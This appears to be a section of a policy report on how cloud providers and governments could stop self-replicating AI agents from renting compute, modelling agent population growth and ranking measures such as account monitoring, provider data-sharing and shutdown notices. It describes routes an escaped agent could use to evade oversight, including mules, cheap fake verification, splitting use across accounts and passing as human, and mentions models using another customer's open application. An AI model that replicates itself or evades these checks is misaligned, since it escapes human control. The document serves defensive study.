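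ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the government had published too little about the threat for anyone to tell whether the cost was justified. There is even less evidence about self-replicating agents, although one that kept spreading could do much more harm than an ordinary attacker.

Defenders can reply that monitoring works better alongside identity checks, which help a provider link a closed account to the same customer's next application. Investigators also use banks' records heavily. American law-enforcement agencies searched the database of banks' reports for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014, according to GAO's 2020 report.

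### An advantage for the largest clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. They could spread a fixed cost over far more customers than a small host. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called identity programmes "cost prohibitive" for small businesses and new entrants, and wanted requirements that varied with a provider's size and risk. If small hosts closed or sold to larger rivals, business would shift to the largest clouds, much as it shifted to large banks in the American counties discussed earlier.

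A rule in one country could also drive business abroad. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) noted that no American ally had announced a similar requirement, so American providers might be at a disadvantage. But according to Allison and Triolo, French AI experts told their president that American reporting rules could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere.

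The Commerce Department considered exempting small providers but decided against it because attackers could use the exempt companies. An agent could do the same. The Digital Chamber (2024), a trade association for blockchain companies, warned that small decentralised providers might lack both the money to check customers and any direct contact with them. Those limits would probably make it hard for such providers to comply, but they would also make an exempt provider attractive to an agent.

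## How strong would the barrier have to be to stop agents multiplying?

Providers can stop a population of agents from growing without refusing every agent, if they make accounts expensive enough, and close them soon enough, that the average account brings in less money than a replacement costs. A small model illustrates how strong that barrier would have to be, though most of its numbers are invented.

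### The model

Let *s* be an account's daily surplus, meaning what the agent has left each day after paying for compute. Let *h* be the chance that the provider closes the account on any given day, and *k* the cost of opening a new one. An account lasts 1/*h* days on average and earns *s*/*h* in that time, so the number of successors it can fund is

R = *s* / (*h* × *k*)

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use a similar number for how many people each infected person infects.

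The cost *k* includes failed attempts. If each attempt costs an agent $1, an account would cost about $7 against the document check that accepted 13.8% of fakes in the Homeland Security tests. Adding the liveness check that accepted 3.3% would raise that to about $220, if the two checks' errors were independent.

Now suppose an account has a surplus of $5 a day and a 5% daily chance of closure. It lasts 20 days on average and earns $100. The table also shows what happens if the provider doubles the chance of closure:

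| Cost of an account (*k*) | R if *h* = 0.05 | Population | R if *h* = 0.10 | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20 | Doubles in under a day | 10 | Doubles in under a day |
| $50 | 2 | Doubles every 14 days | 1 | Stays level |
| $200 | 0.5 | Halves every 28 days | 0.25 | Halves every 9 days |

Verification raises *k* and monitoring raises *h*, and their effects multiply. Doubling either halves R, and doubling both cuts it by three-quarters. Neither works well if the other is very weak. If an agent needed only a fake American phone verification, which costs 26 cents, the provider would have to close accounts after about 75 minutes on average to stop growth. If accounts lasted 1,000 days, even a $1,000 barrier would leave R at 5.

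Growth stops when *h* × *k*, the average daily cost of replacing closed accounts, exceeds the surplus, which here is $5 a day.

The formula assumes that an agent keeps its savings when it loses an account. If the savings are lost with the account, an account must survive ten days to save the $50 needed for a successor, and only 60% last that long. R then falls from 2 to about 1.5, and the barrier needed to stop growth falls from $100 to about $68. Chance also matters more when there are few accounts. With R at 1.5, a population dies out about two-thirds of the time if it starts from one account, but only about 2% of the time if it starts from ten.

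### How long abusive accounts last

No provider seems to have published how long agents keep their accounts, but researchers have measured the lifetimes of other kinds of abuse.

The figure closest to the invented 5% comes from blacklists of internet addresses. *A Large-scale Analysis of Cloud Service Abuse Attack* (Fukushi, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) checked 45 blacklists daily for 43 days. On an average day, the lists contained 7,838 addresses from Amazon's cloud and 2,521 from Microsoft's. By the next day, 436 of the Amazon addresses and 94 of the Microsoft addresses had been replaced. *A Comprehensive Measurement of Cloud Service Abuse* (Fukushi, Chiba and colleagues, 2021), a longer study of four clouds, also found a daily turnover of about 5%. But many blacklists keep an address for 30 days whether or not the abuse continues, so the match with the invented number may be a coincidence.

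Other measurements suggest longer lifetimes. In *The Role of Cloud Services in Malicious Software*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti traced servers that malware contacted on Amazon's cloud between 2008 and 2014. Certain domains used only for malware stayed active for 110 days on average, and some kept the same address for more than a year and a half. Over the years, these domains did not leave the cloud any sooner after researchers had analysed the malware. But a domain can move between accounts, so an account may not have lasted as long.

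Han and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers sent cloud providers 19 abuse reports. Providers investigated only seven, but when they removed a malicious server, they took an average of 4.3 days after the report. Such a server may therefore run for much of its lifetime before anyone reports it.

Quiet abuse can last even longer. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that PDFs planted on hosting services to lure people to other sites stayed online for about five months on average. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) followed accounts that advertised fake technical support on five social networks. When the researchers checked again six months later, the networks had still not suspended 68.7% of them. The networks suspended about 35% of the rest within a day of their first post, but took 33 days on average.

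These suspensions show a weakness in the model, which gives every account the same chance of closure each day. Some accounts may be easy to spot while others look ordinary for months. R depends on the average lifetime, which a few long-lived accounts can raise a lot. If a provider closed half of all accounts on the first day and the other half after 200 days, the average would still be about 100 days.

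The next table uses the measurements to calculate the barrier needed to stop growth if the surplus is $5 a day. The Google row uses the 68% of purchased accounts that Google disabled within a month. The row on hijacked cloud resources uses *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), which found that owners recovered many hijacked domains within 15 days, but more than a third stayed hijacked for over 65 days. Both rows assume a constant rate of closure.

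| Type of abuse | Average lifetime | Account cost that stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted cloud addresses | 20 days | $100 |
| Purchased Google accounts | 27 days | $135 |
| Hijacked cloud resources | Roughly 60 days | $300 |
| Malware domains on Amazon's cloud | 110 days | $550 |
| Spam accounts on social networks | At least 130 days | $650 |
| Clickbait PDFs | About 150 days | $750 |

None of these rows concerns accounts that rent specialised chips, and most of the data are old. Still, they suggest that an agent's account would last longer than 20 days, at least until providers start looking for agents.

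### How much an agent earns

An agent with a surplus of $50 a day can afford an account that costs ten times as much as one with a surplus of $5 can. With *h* at 0.05, a $500 account would still leave R at 2, and the account would have to cost $1,000 to stop growth. The same is true for ten small copies that share an account and each clear $5 a day, so a quota on what one account can rent can slow growth even if every copy earns as much as before.

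The surplus is also volatile, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose a small copy earns $17 a day and pays $12 in rent. If rents rose by 38%, as they did on Vast.ai when cryptocurrency miners moved in, the surplus would fall from $5 to 44 cents, and R from 2 to about 0.2. If the copy's income doubled instead, R would rise to almost 9. A large population of agents might reduce its own surplus by bidding up rents and competing for the same work.

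There is little evidence on what agents earn. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 benchmark in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but models have improved greatly since then. It also cites a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. After paying $12 a day in rent, that agent would have about $17 a day left, so it could afford an account that cost up to about $330 and lasted 20 days. But this is one person's report of one week, and many copies writing similar posts would probably earn less each.

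*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates the financial side in more detail. Its servers share videos, hold Bitcoin and follow fixed rules for when to rent another server, which costs €98 per 30 days. With €10,000 at the start and no income, the population grew to 33 servers within 25 days and died out by day 153. With income, the population had 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 days.

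Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times the rent, partly because about half the simulated payments got lost, and they paused it whenever the population reached 60. Servers shut down because they couldn't pay the rent, and no provider closed any for abuse. The simulation therefore shows that the bookkeeping can work without a person, but it doesn't test a barrier.

### Closing accounts together

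Closing linked accounts together raises *h* for all of them. Suppose accounts come in linked groups of ten, each account has a 5% daily chance of detection, and the provider closes the whole group when it detects any one account. Each account's daily chance of closure rises to about 40%, and with *k* at $50, R falls from 2 to 0.25. Even if the accounts were linked only in pairs, R would fall to about 1.

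Fraudsters often leave such links. According to Help Net Security's *For some cloud services more than 75% of accounts are utilized by hackers*, the fraud-detection company DataVisor found that coordinated groups were behind more than 90% of fake registrations on social platforms and over 40% of fraudulent applications in finance. These are a vendor's figures from 2018, and they can include only detected groups. An agent could avoid linking its accounts, but that would raise *k*.

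### Cheaper routes to compute

An agent can use the least expensive route to an account. If a forged identity costs $220 per successful account but a mule charges $50, then *k* is $50, and a better document check won't change that. Fraudulent accounts are also sold online, and DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that the websites selling them have kept expanding since late 2024. It also reports that easily obtained email accounts help people register fraudulently for cloud and AI services.

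Unverified supply keeps *k* low but limits how many copies can run. Suppose 120 unverified machines are available at $5 per account, and accounts elsewhere cost $200. The agents would fill the 120 machines within about a week. After replacing closed accounts, they would have $570 a day left, enough to open almost three of the $200 accounts. R for those accounts is only 0.5, but the daily surplus from the unverified machines would keep about 114 of them running. The total population would be roughly double what the unverified machines could hold.

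Limited hardware would also slow growth as the population got larger. *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, puts the limit at a few million copies at most, because the model its agents use is so large.

Stolen accounts have their own values of *k* and *h*. Their surplus also differs because the victim pays the rent, so a copy that earns $17 a day would keep all of it. That would come to $357 over the three weeks that thieves used METR's key, and $34 over the two days of misuse in the Mexican case. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that login details exposed on websites stayed public for 12 months on average, although those for cloud services disappeared sooner. A key may stop working while it is still public, however.

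### When R is below 1

An R below 1 means a population can't sustain itself, but new agents may keep arriving from outside. With *k* at $200 and *h* at 0.05, ten new accounts a day from people releasing agents would keep about 400 running. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves a more general version of this. If a growing authorised population keeps producing unauthorised copies, their expected number can grow without limit even though each unauthorised lineage is certain to die out.

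Cadotte also shows that two lineages that each decline alone can grow together if each helps the other reproduce. For example, an agent that is good at earning money but bad at opening accounts might trade with one that has the opposite strengths. Testing either agent alone would not reveal that the two could multiply together.

An average can also hide a few successful agents. Suppose 990 accounts clear $2 a day and ten clear $10, with *k* at $50 and *h* at 0.05. The population appears to be under control because the average R is about 0.83, but R for the ten is 4. If their successors inherit whatever makes them successful, they will number about 900 after a month and outnumber the rest. The barrier therefore has to be strong enough to stop the highest earners from multiplying.

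Whether a population of agents grows can also depend on its size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers to run more agents. When agents work independently, their model has the same threshold as the one here: the population grows only if additions exceed losses. But if agents collaborate, their chance of success rises with their number, so a population that would shrink if it were small can grow if it is large enough.

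In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate for their population to grow, and each doubling of the population cuts the failure rate by about 2.4%. The population then grows if it has more than 463 agents and shrinks if it has fewer. If extra agents partly duplicate one another's work, the threshold rises to about 1,714. Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers for illustration, and the closest public test results they found covered at most 16 agents.

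Agents that rent compute could similarly benefit from being numerous, by telling one another which providers accept them. This would lower *k*. But a larger population would also be easier to notice, which would raise *h*. Crawley and Tanaka's main model leaves out this increase in *h* and assumes that compute never becomes scarce, so it may exaggerate growth.

### What data would narrow the range

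The price of compute is the only well-known number used to calculate R. With the surplus fixed at $5 a day, a 26-cent account that lasts 150 days gives an R of nearly 2,900, while a $220 account that lasts 20 days gives 0.45. Both cases use figures measured in related settings, so the model doesn't show whether agents could multiply today.

Providers could narrow the range for *h* by publishing the opening and closing dates of accounts they shut for abuse. Researchers would also need to run test accounts, because providers' records leave out the accounts they never noticed. To estimate *k*, researchers could buy verified compute accounts from illicit sellers with the providers' permission, as Thomas and colleagues did with Google accounts, and record how many worked. Measuring the surplus requires a test that counts an agent's income and costs together over several weeks. *Self-Sovereign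 Agent* found no comprehensive benchmark of this kind in April 2026.

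## What enforcement is feasible?

Most measures available to governments and providers would make an agent's account more expensive or get it closed sooner. Large cloud providers could introduce some of these measures within months. Others would require a new law or a way to enforce rules on hosts that have so far ignored the police.

### Light checks for small accounts

Under tiered checks, a small customer gives a phone number and a payment card, and faces a full identity check only after passing a set level of spending or number of chips. This spares most honest customers the cost and intrusion of a full check. A provider could start today by adding an identity check to its quotas, and a government could require tiered checks by law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) favours concentrating on the few customers able to train the most advanced models. Providers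 could investigate those customers as thoroughly as banks investigate high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

With a much lower threshold, tiers would also work fairly well against large copies of an agent. If the full check began at $1,000 a month, an agent renting eight H200 chips at Runpod's price would face it within a day. The agent could not practically avoid the check by renting one chip on each of eight accounts, because the chips hold different parts of one model and need very fast links between them.

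Small copies could stay below the threshold. At $12 a day, each spends about $360 a month, so two can share an account and 100 copies need 50 accounts. If the light check is only an American phone verification at 26 cents, verifying 50 accounts costs $13. Lowering the threshold to $300 would catch a single copy after 25 days, but it would also catch every hobbyist who runs one graphics card all month. Providers that use tiers therefore need a way to detect when several small accounts belong together.

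### Detecting split workloads

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch customers who split their use to stay below a threshold. They have in mind a company that secretly trains a very large model. The company might do this in stages, spread the work over several accounts at once, or disguise it as something else.

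In Seferis and Fist's method, the provider first compares each job a customer runs with limits on total operations, operations per second and the rate at which servers exchange data. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. They suggest a limit of about 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's executive order required developers to report, so that the provider can still detect the pieces of a split job.

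A program then adds up the computation in each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, and also simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined amount or speed of computation is too high, the program flags the customer for inspection. Seferis and Fist think disguising training would not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

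The argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host such large training jobs.
- Those providers can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' data.
- They verify their customers.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
- The developer wants the finished model within about 18 months.

Because of the last assumption, the method only has to slow a developer down. Seferis and Fist would count a delay of three years or more as success, since the secret model would be out of date by then.

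Little of this applies to small copies of an agent. Far more than ten hosts can run one, and an agent has no deadline. A server with eight H200s would take about four years to reach even the lower limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the speed limit corresponds to 10²⁶ operations in three years, a customer would need about 130 such servers running at full speed to exceed it. The program also adds up jobs by customer, so 50 false identities would count as 50 customers.

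Copies of an agent can also work without exchanging much data. This resembles the one failure Seferis and Fist concede, a training job whose parts hardly communicate. They consider such jobs unlikely for the largest models, because the experiments they cite used only four groups of eight chips, but so little communication would be normal for agents.

Other researchers doubt the method is secure even for training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that it fails if hosts cannot recognise disguised training. The paper looks for a physical trace of the backward pass, the step in which a model learns from its errors, which takes about twice as much computation as producing an answer. But an agent running on a finished model does no backward pass, so even a better detector of hidden training would miss it. A more useful program would count together all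 accounts that share a card, document or device, whatever they compute.

### Monitoring accounts without reading customers' data

Ongoing monitoring could catch agents that have passed an onboarding check. Providers can introduce it through their terms of service, and a regulator could make it compulsory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already collect much of what they would need:

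| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | No | – |

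Software can use such measurements to identify the kind of job a customer is running. In one test, it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify. An error rate of 5% might also be too high if each error led to a report to the government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested such classification against customers who disguise their work.

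Even perfect classification would not distinguish an agent from the thousands of honest customers who also run trained models. Heim and colleagues give a worm-like AI system as an example of something providers might disable, but they conclude that providers cannot currently single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

Heavy compute use may not reveal an agent either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether even compute-heavy misuse would be unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. It also doubts that it would be legally and commercially feasible for providers to inspect content on the scale required.

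Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and assessed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They considered replication across servers very informative, but hard to detect without a regulator's access to private records. They rated round-the-clock activity poorly because it is easy to mimic. They considered traffic to companies that sell access to advanced models the most promising place to look, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of a few large providers each time it reasons. An agent running its own downloaded weights sends no such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case of an uncontrolled system on which to test any of these traces.

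A single copy may therefore look ordinary, so the best use of monitoring is probably to find linked accounts. Besides shared cards and devices, a provider could look for accounts that start the same software in the same order or pay from the same wallet. Large cloud providers already look for such groups in fraud cases.

Monitoring can also help against agents that never opened an account, such as the OpenAI models that used an open application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Modal said its own platform was not compromised (Moyo, 2026, *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*). A provider could still look for applications left open and restrict them or warn their owners.

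### Sharing between providers

Each provider has records only of its own customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread their use across others. Blocklists shared between providers would prevent some of this.

American banking law offers a model. Under Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, banks that register with FinCEN can tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and the law protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Investigators can also send names through FinCEN to banks, which have two weeks to search their records and report any match.

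Compute providers could similarly share information about customers without exchanging names. Seferis and Fist suggest coded customer identifiers, and the same method could work for document numbers and payment cards. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already exchange records with other companies to prevent fraud. Large cloud providers could start with those arrangements, but a broader scheme would probably need Congress to protect providers from lawsuits and competition law.

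Hosts could close a mule's accounts much sooner by sharing detections. Suppose an agent pays a mule $100 to open accounts at 20 hosts, or $5 per account, and each host independently has a 5% chance of detecting its account each day. If the hosts don't share, the accounts last 20 days on average. If every host closes its account as soon as one of them detects the mule, there is a 64% chance each day that all 20 will close (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The accounts then last less than two days on average, and the agent has to find another mule.

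These numbers hold only if all 20 hosts take part and their chances of detecting the agent are independent. An agent that used a new false identity at each host would lose less, unless the accounts shared a card or device. One provider's mistake could also lock an honest customer out of all the others, so a blocklist would need expiry dates and a way to appeal.

Shared suspicion reports would be useful when a provider is unsure. A central body could combine three weak suspicions about the same card into a strong one. It would have to work much faster than the system that handles banks' reports.

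### Duties on resellers and marketplaces

A rule that covers only the company that owns the machines misses customers who rent through a reseller. The owner could require its resellers to verify their customers, and cut off resellers that don't. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have made this compulsory for foreign resellers of American compute. Governments could extend the duty to domestic resellers, and to marketplaces where private owners list spare graphics cards. The marketplace handles the payments, so it can check customers more easily than the card's owner can.

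Criminal hosting already depends on resale. According to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), hosts that served criminals once kept their own machines in countries with weak laws. Their customers now typically rent disposable virtual servers, which lets them blend in with honest users of large networks. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes Stark Industries, a host registered in Britain, as mainly a front for its parent company, PQ.Hosting. Resellers could sell PQ.Hosting's servers under the Stark name, and the parent company never dealt with the customers.

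A duty of this kind helped with .cn domain names, although the price also rose and the registry could stop a careless registrar from selling. For compute, Heim and colleagues suggest licensing providers and making access to the most advanced chips depend on compliance. That would give a government real power over companies that buy new data-centre chips, but not over the owners of gaming cards. A decentralised network might also have no company to impose the duty on.

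### Action against hosts that ignore complaints

"Bulletproof" hosts rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints, so verification duties and shared blocklists will have little effect on these hosts. Governments can instead forbid businesses to deal with them, seize their property or arrest the people who run them. Cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how well enforcement works depends largely on what a government seizes.

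The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries and the two brothers who ran it on 20 May 2025. The press had reported the planned sanctions twelve days earlier, and Stark had been moving its Russian internet addresses to another company since April. Nine days after the sanctions, PQ.Hosting announced that a new company called THE.Hosting had taken over its business. The Dutch firm behind THE.Hosting had presented itself as a recruitment agency. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" and thought the EU's failure to sanction PQ.Hosting may have been a critical gap. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) identified another gap, the omission of a Dutch host called MIRhosting.

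Dutch investigators did more damage a year later, on 18 May 2026, when they arrested two men linked to Stark's successor, searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). They suspect the men of violating the sanctions, as The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* reports. So the sanctions did little on their own, but may have given the police a crime to investigate.

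The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another large host, Media Land, in November 2025. Its owner's main service for criminals collapsed only in late April 2026, and regular customers left. By then the owner was facing criminal proceedings in Moscow over payment fraud, so the sanctions may have contributed little to the collapse. Intel 471 found that newer hosts were replacing older ones and that the market had become more fragmented.

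American authorities have mostly been able to reach these hosts' names and websites. In July 2026 prosecutors unsealed a two-year-old indictment of three Russians and their hosting services, accused of helping attackers cause more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. In October American authorities seized the main domain of a host called Virtualine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine responded to police requests by offering to move the customer's server to an unaffiliated shell company and switch it back on. It had ignored notices from authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia about sexual images of children, and was still hosting a related site when the department announced the seizure.

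*Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments made to bulletproof hosts in 2026 that the research firm TRM Labs could trace. But TRM Labs cautioned that losing a domain affects how customers find a host and does not show that its servers have stopped.

Seizing machines should work better against hosts that rent out specialised chips. A server with eight B200s costs $600,000, so a host that lost 800 of these servers would lose $480 million of equipment and could not recover by changing its name. Ordinary servers are much cheaper to replace, and a copy of an agent needs only one if it pays to use a commercial model.

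Compute has no single registry, but hosts need internet addresses, so the regional registries that allocate them offer another point of control. Recorded Future thinks Stark recovered quickly partly because RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and nearby regions, did not meaningfully intervene as Stark moved its addresses between companies. If a registry could freeze such transfers during an investigation, a sanctioned host would find it harder to return within days.

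### Tying agents to people

Some officials and consultants want AI agents to carry their own identification. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, describes how a business would handle an agent's request. The business would check the digital signature of whoever runs the agent, and then whether the person behind the agent had permitted the action. It would also apply its own limits, and issue a receipt so that the person could challenge or undo what the agent had done. A compute provider could use such a scheme to link each agent to somebody responsible for it, and to refuse requests for servers that this person had not authorised.

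Schemes for identifying agents are at an early stage, though some cloud-based agents already sign their requests. The American government still had no common system for identifying agents across its agencies in August 2026, but it planned pilots for the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Loosemore acknowledges that the scheme covers only agents that volunteer or have to use it, so an agent can avoid it by not declaring itself. When an agent works through a person's browser, the business may receive the same cookies and device signals as it would from the person. An escaped agent has nobody to sign for it and good reason to pass as human. A provider could ban unsigned agents, but to enforce the ban it would have to distinguish them from people.

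Loosemore's fallback is to limit the action instead, for example with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the account holder. A provider might require confirmation before an account rented its tenth server, whether or not it suspected an agent. That could stop an intruder in a stolen account, or an honest customer's agent that had gone out of control, because the real owner would refuse. It would not stop an agent working through a mule, who would confirm the request.

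### Shutdown on notice

Providers can already close accounts quickly. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, since providers control the hardware and do it routinely. But providers have no duty to act by a deadline once somebody reports an agent. A government could impose such a duty on every provider in its territory and require a contact point staffed day and night.

Since June 2022, the EU has required hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The law mainly applies to services that publish what their users upload, but a similar rule for compute would be simple to write.

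A deadline would help only after someone had noticed the agent. In the study cited by Han and colleagues, providers that removed a malicious server did so an average of 4.3 days after it was reported. If an agent's account runs for 20 days before anyone reports it, cutting the response time to an hour reduces its total running time by about 18%. The delay matters much more if the agent is spreading quickly. A population that doubles every 14 days grows by about a quarter in 4.3 days, while one that doubles daily becomes about 20 times larger.

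False notices are the main danger, since a business could try to shut down a competitor by reporting it. Governments could limit urgent notices to approved senders. Heim and colleagues describe milder steps, such as restricting an account's compute while the provider investigates. Freezing a server instead of deleting it would also preserve evidence, such as payment records that point to the agent's other accounts.

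### Cooperation across borders

A national deadline does not bind a host in another country, as the notices to Virtualine show. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the FATF to align countries' rules and exchange information. Countries that did not join might lose access to advanced chips, whose manufacture the United States and its partners largely control.

Heim and colleagues describe other obstacles besides governments that keep their rules loose to attract business. Restricting chip sales could hurt American chip companies, and the threat of doing so would weaken if other countries learned to make equally good chips. Privacy law is also an obstacle, since the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report European customers to European governments instead.

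Even if countries agreed, the FATF's history suggests that stricter laws would not guarantee stricter checks. Governments could probably agree sooner on something narrower, such as honouring one another's shutdown notices for agents.

### Which measures to introduce first

This ranking is a rough judgement, since nobody has tested these measures against self-replicating agents. The times are just as uncertain, because India's order to hosting providers took effect within five months, while the Commerce Department's rule was still a proposal more than a year after it appeared.

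| Rank | Measure | Effect on small copies | Effect on large copies | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring for linked accounts | Moderate | Large | Months at large clouds |
| 2 | Sharing between providers | Large if small hosts join | Large | 1–2 years |
| 3 | Shutdown on notice | Moderate | Moderate | Months if voluntary |
| 4 | Tiered checks | Small | Large | Months if voluntary |
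| 5 | Duties on resellers and marketplaces | Moderate | Moderate | 1–3 years |
| 6 | Action against hosts | Small | Moderate if police seize chips | Months to years per case |
| 7 | International agreement | Moderate | Large | 5 years or more |
| 8 | Agent identity schemes | Small | Small | 1–3 years |
| 9 | Detection of split training | None | Very small | 2 years or more |

Monitoring ranks first because sharing and shutdown both depend on someone noticing an agent. Sharing might reduce the number of small copies more than monitoring would, but only if small hosts take part, and they have the least money and staff for it. The international agreement would rank higher if it could be ready sooner.

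Tighter checks at the large clouds alone would push agents towards resellers and small hosts. Reseller duties and legal protection for sharing information take longest to pass, so governments could reduce that shift by starting work on them at the same time as the tighter checks.
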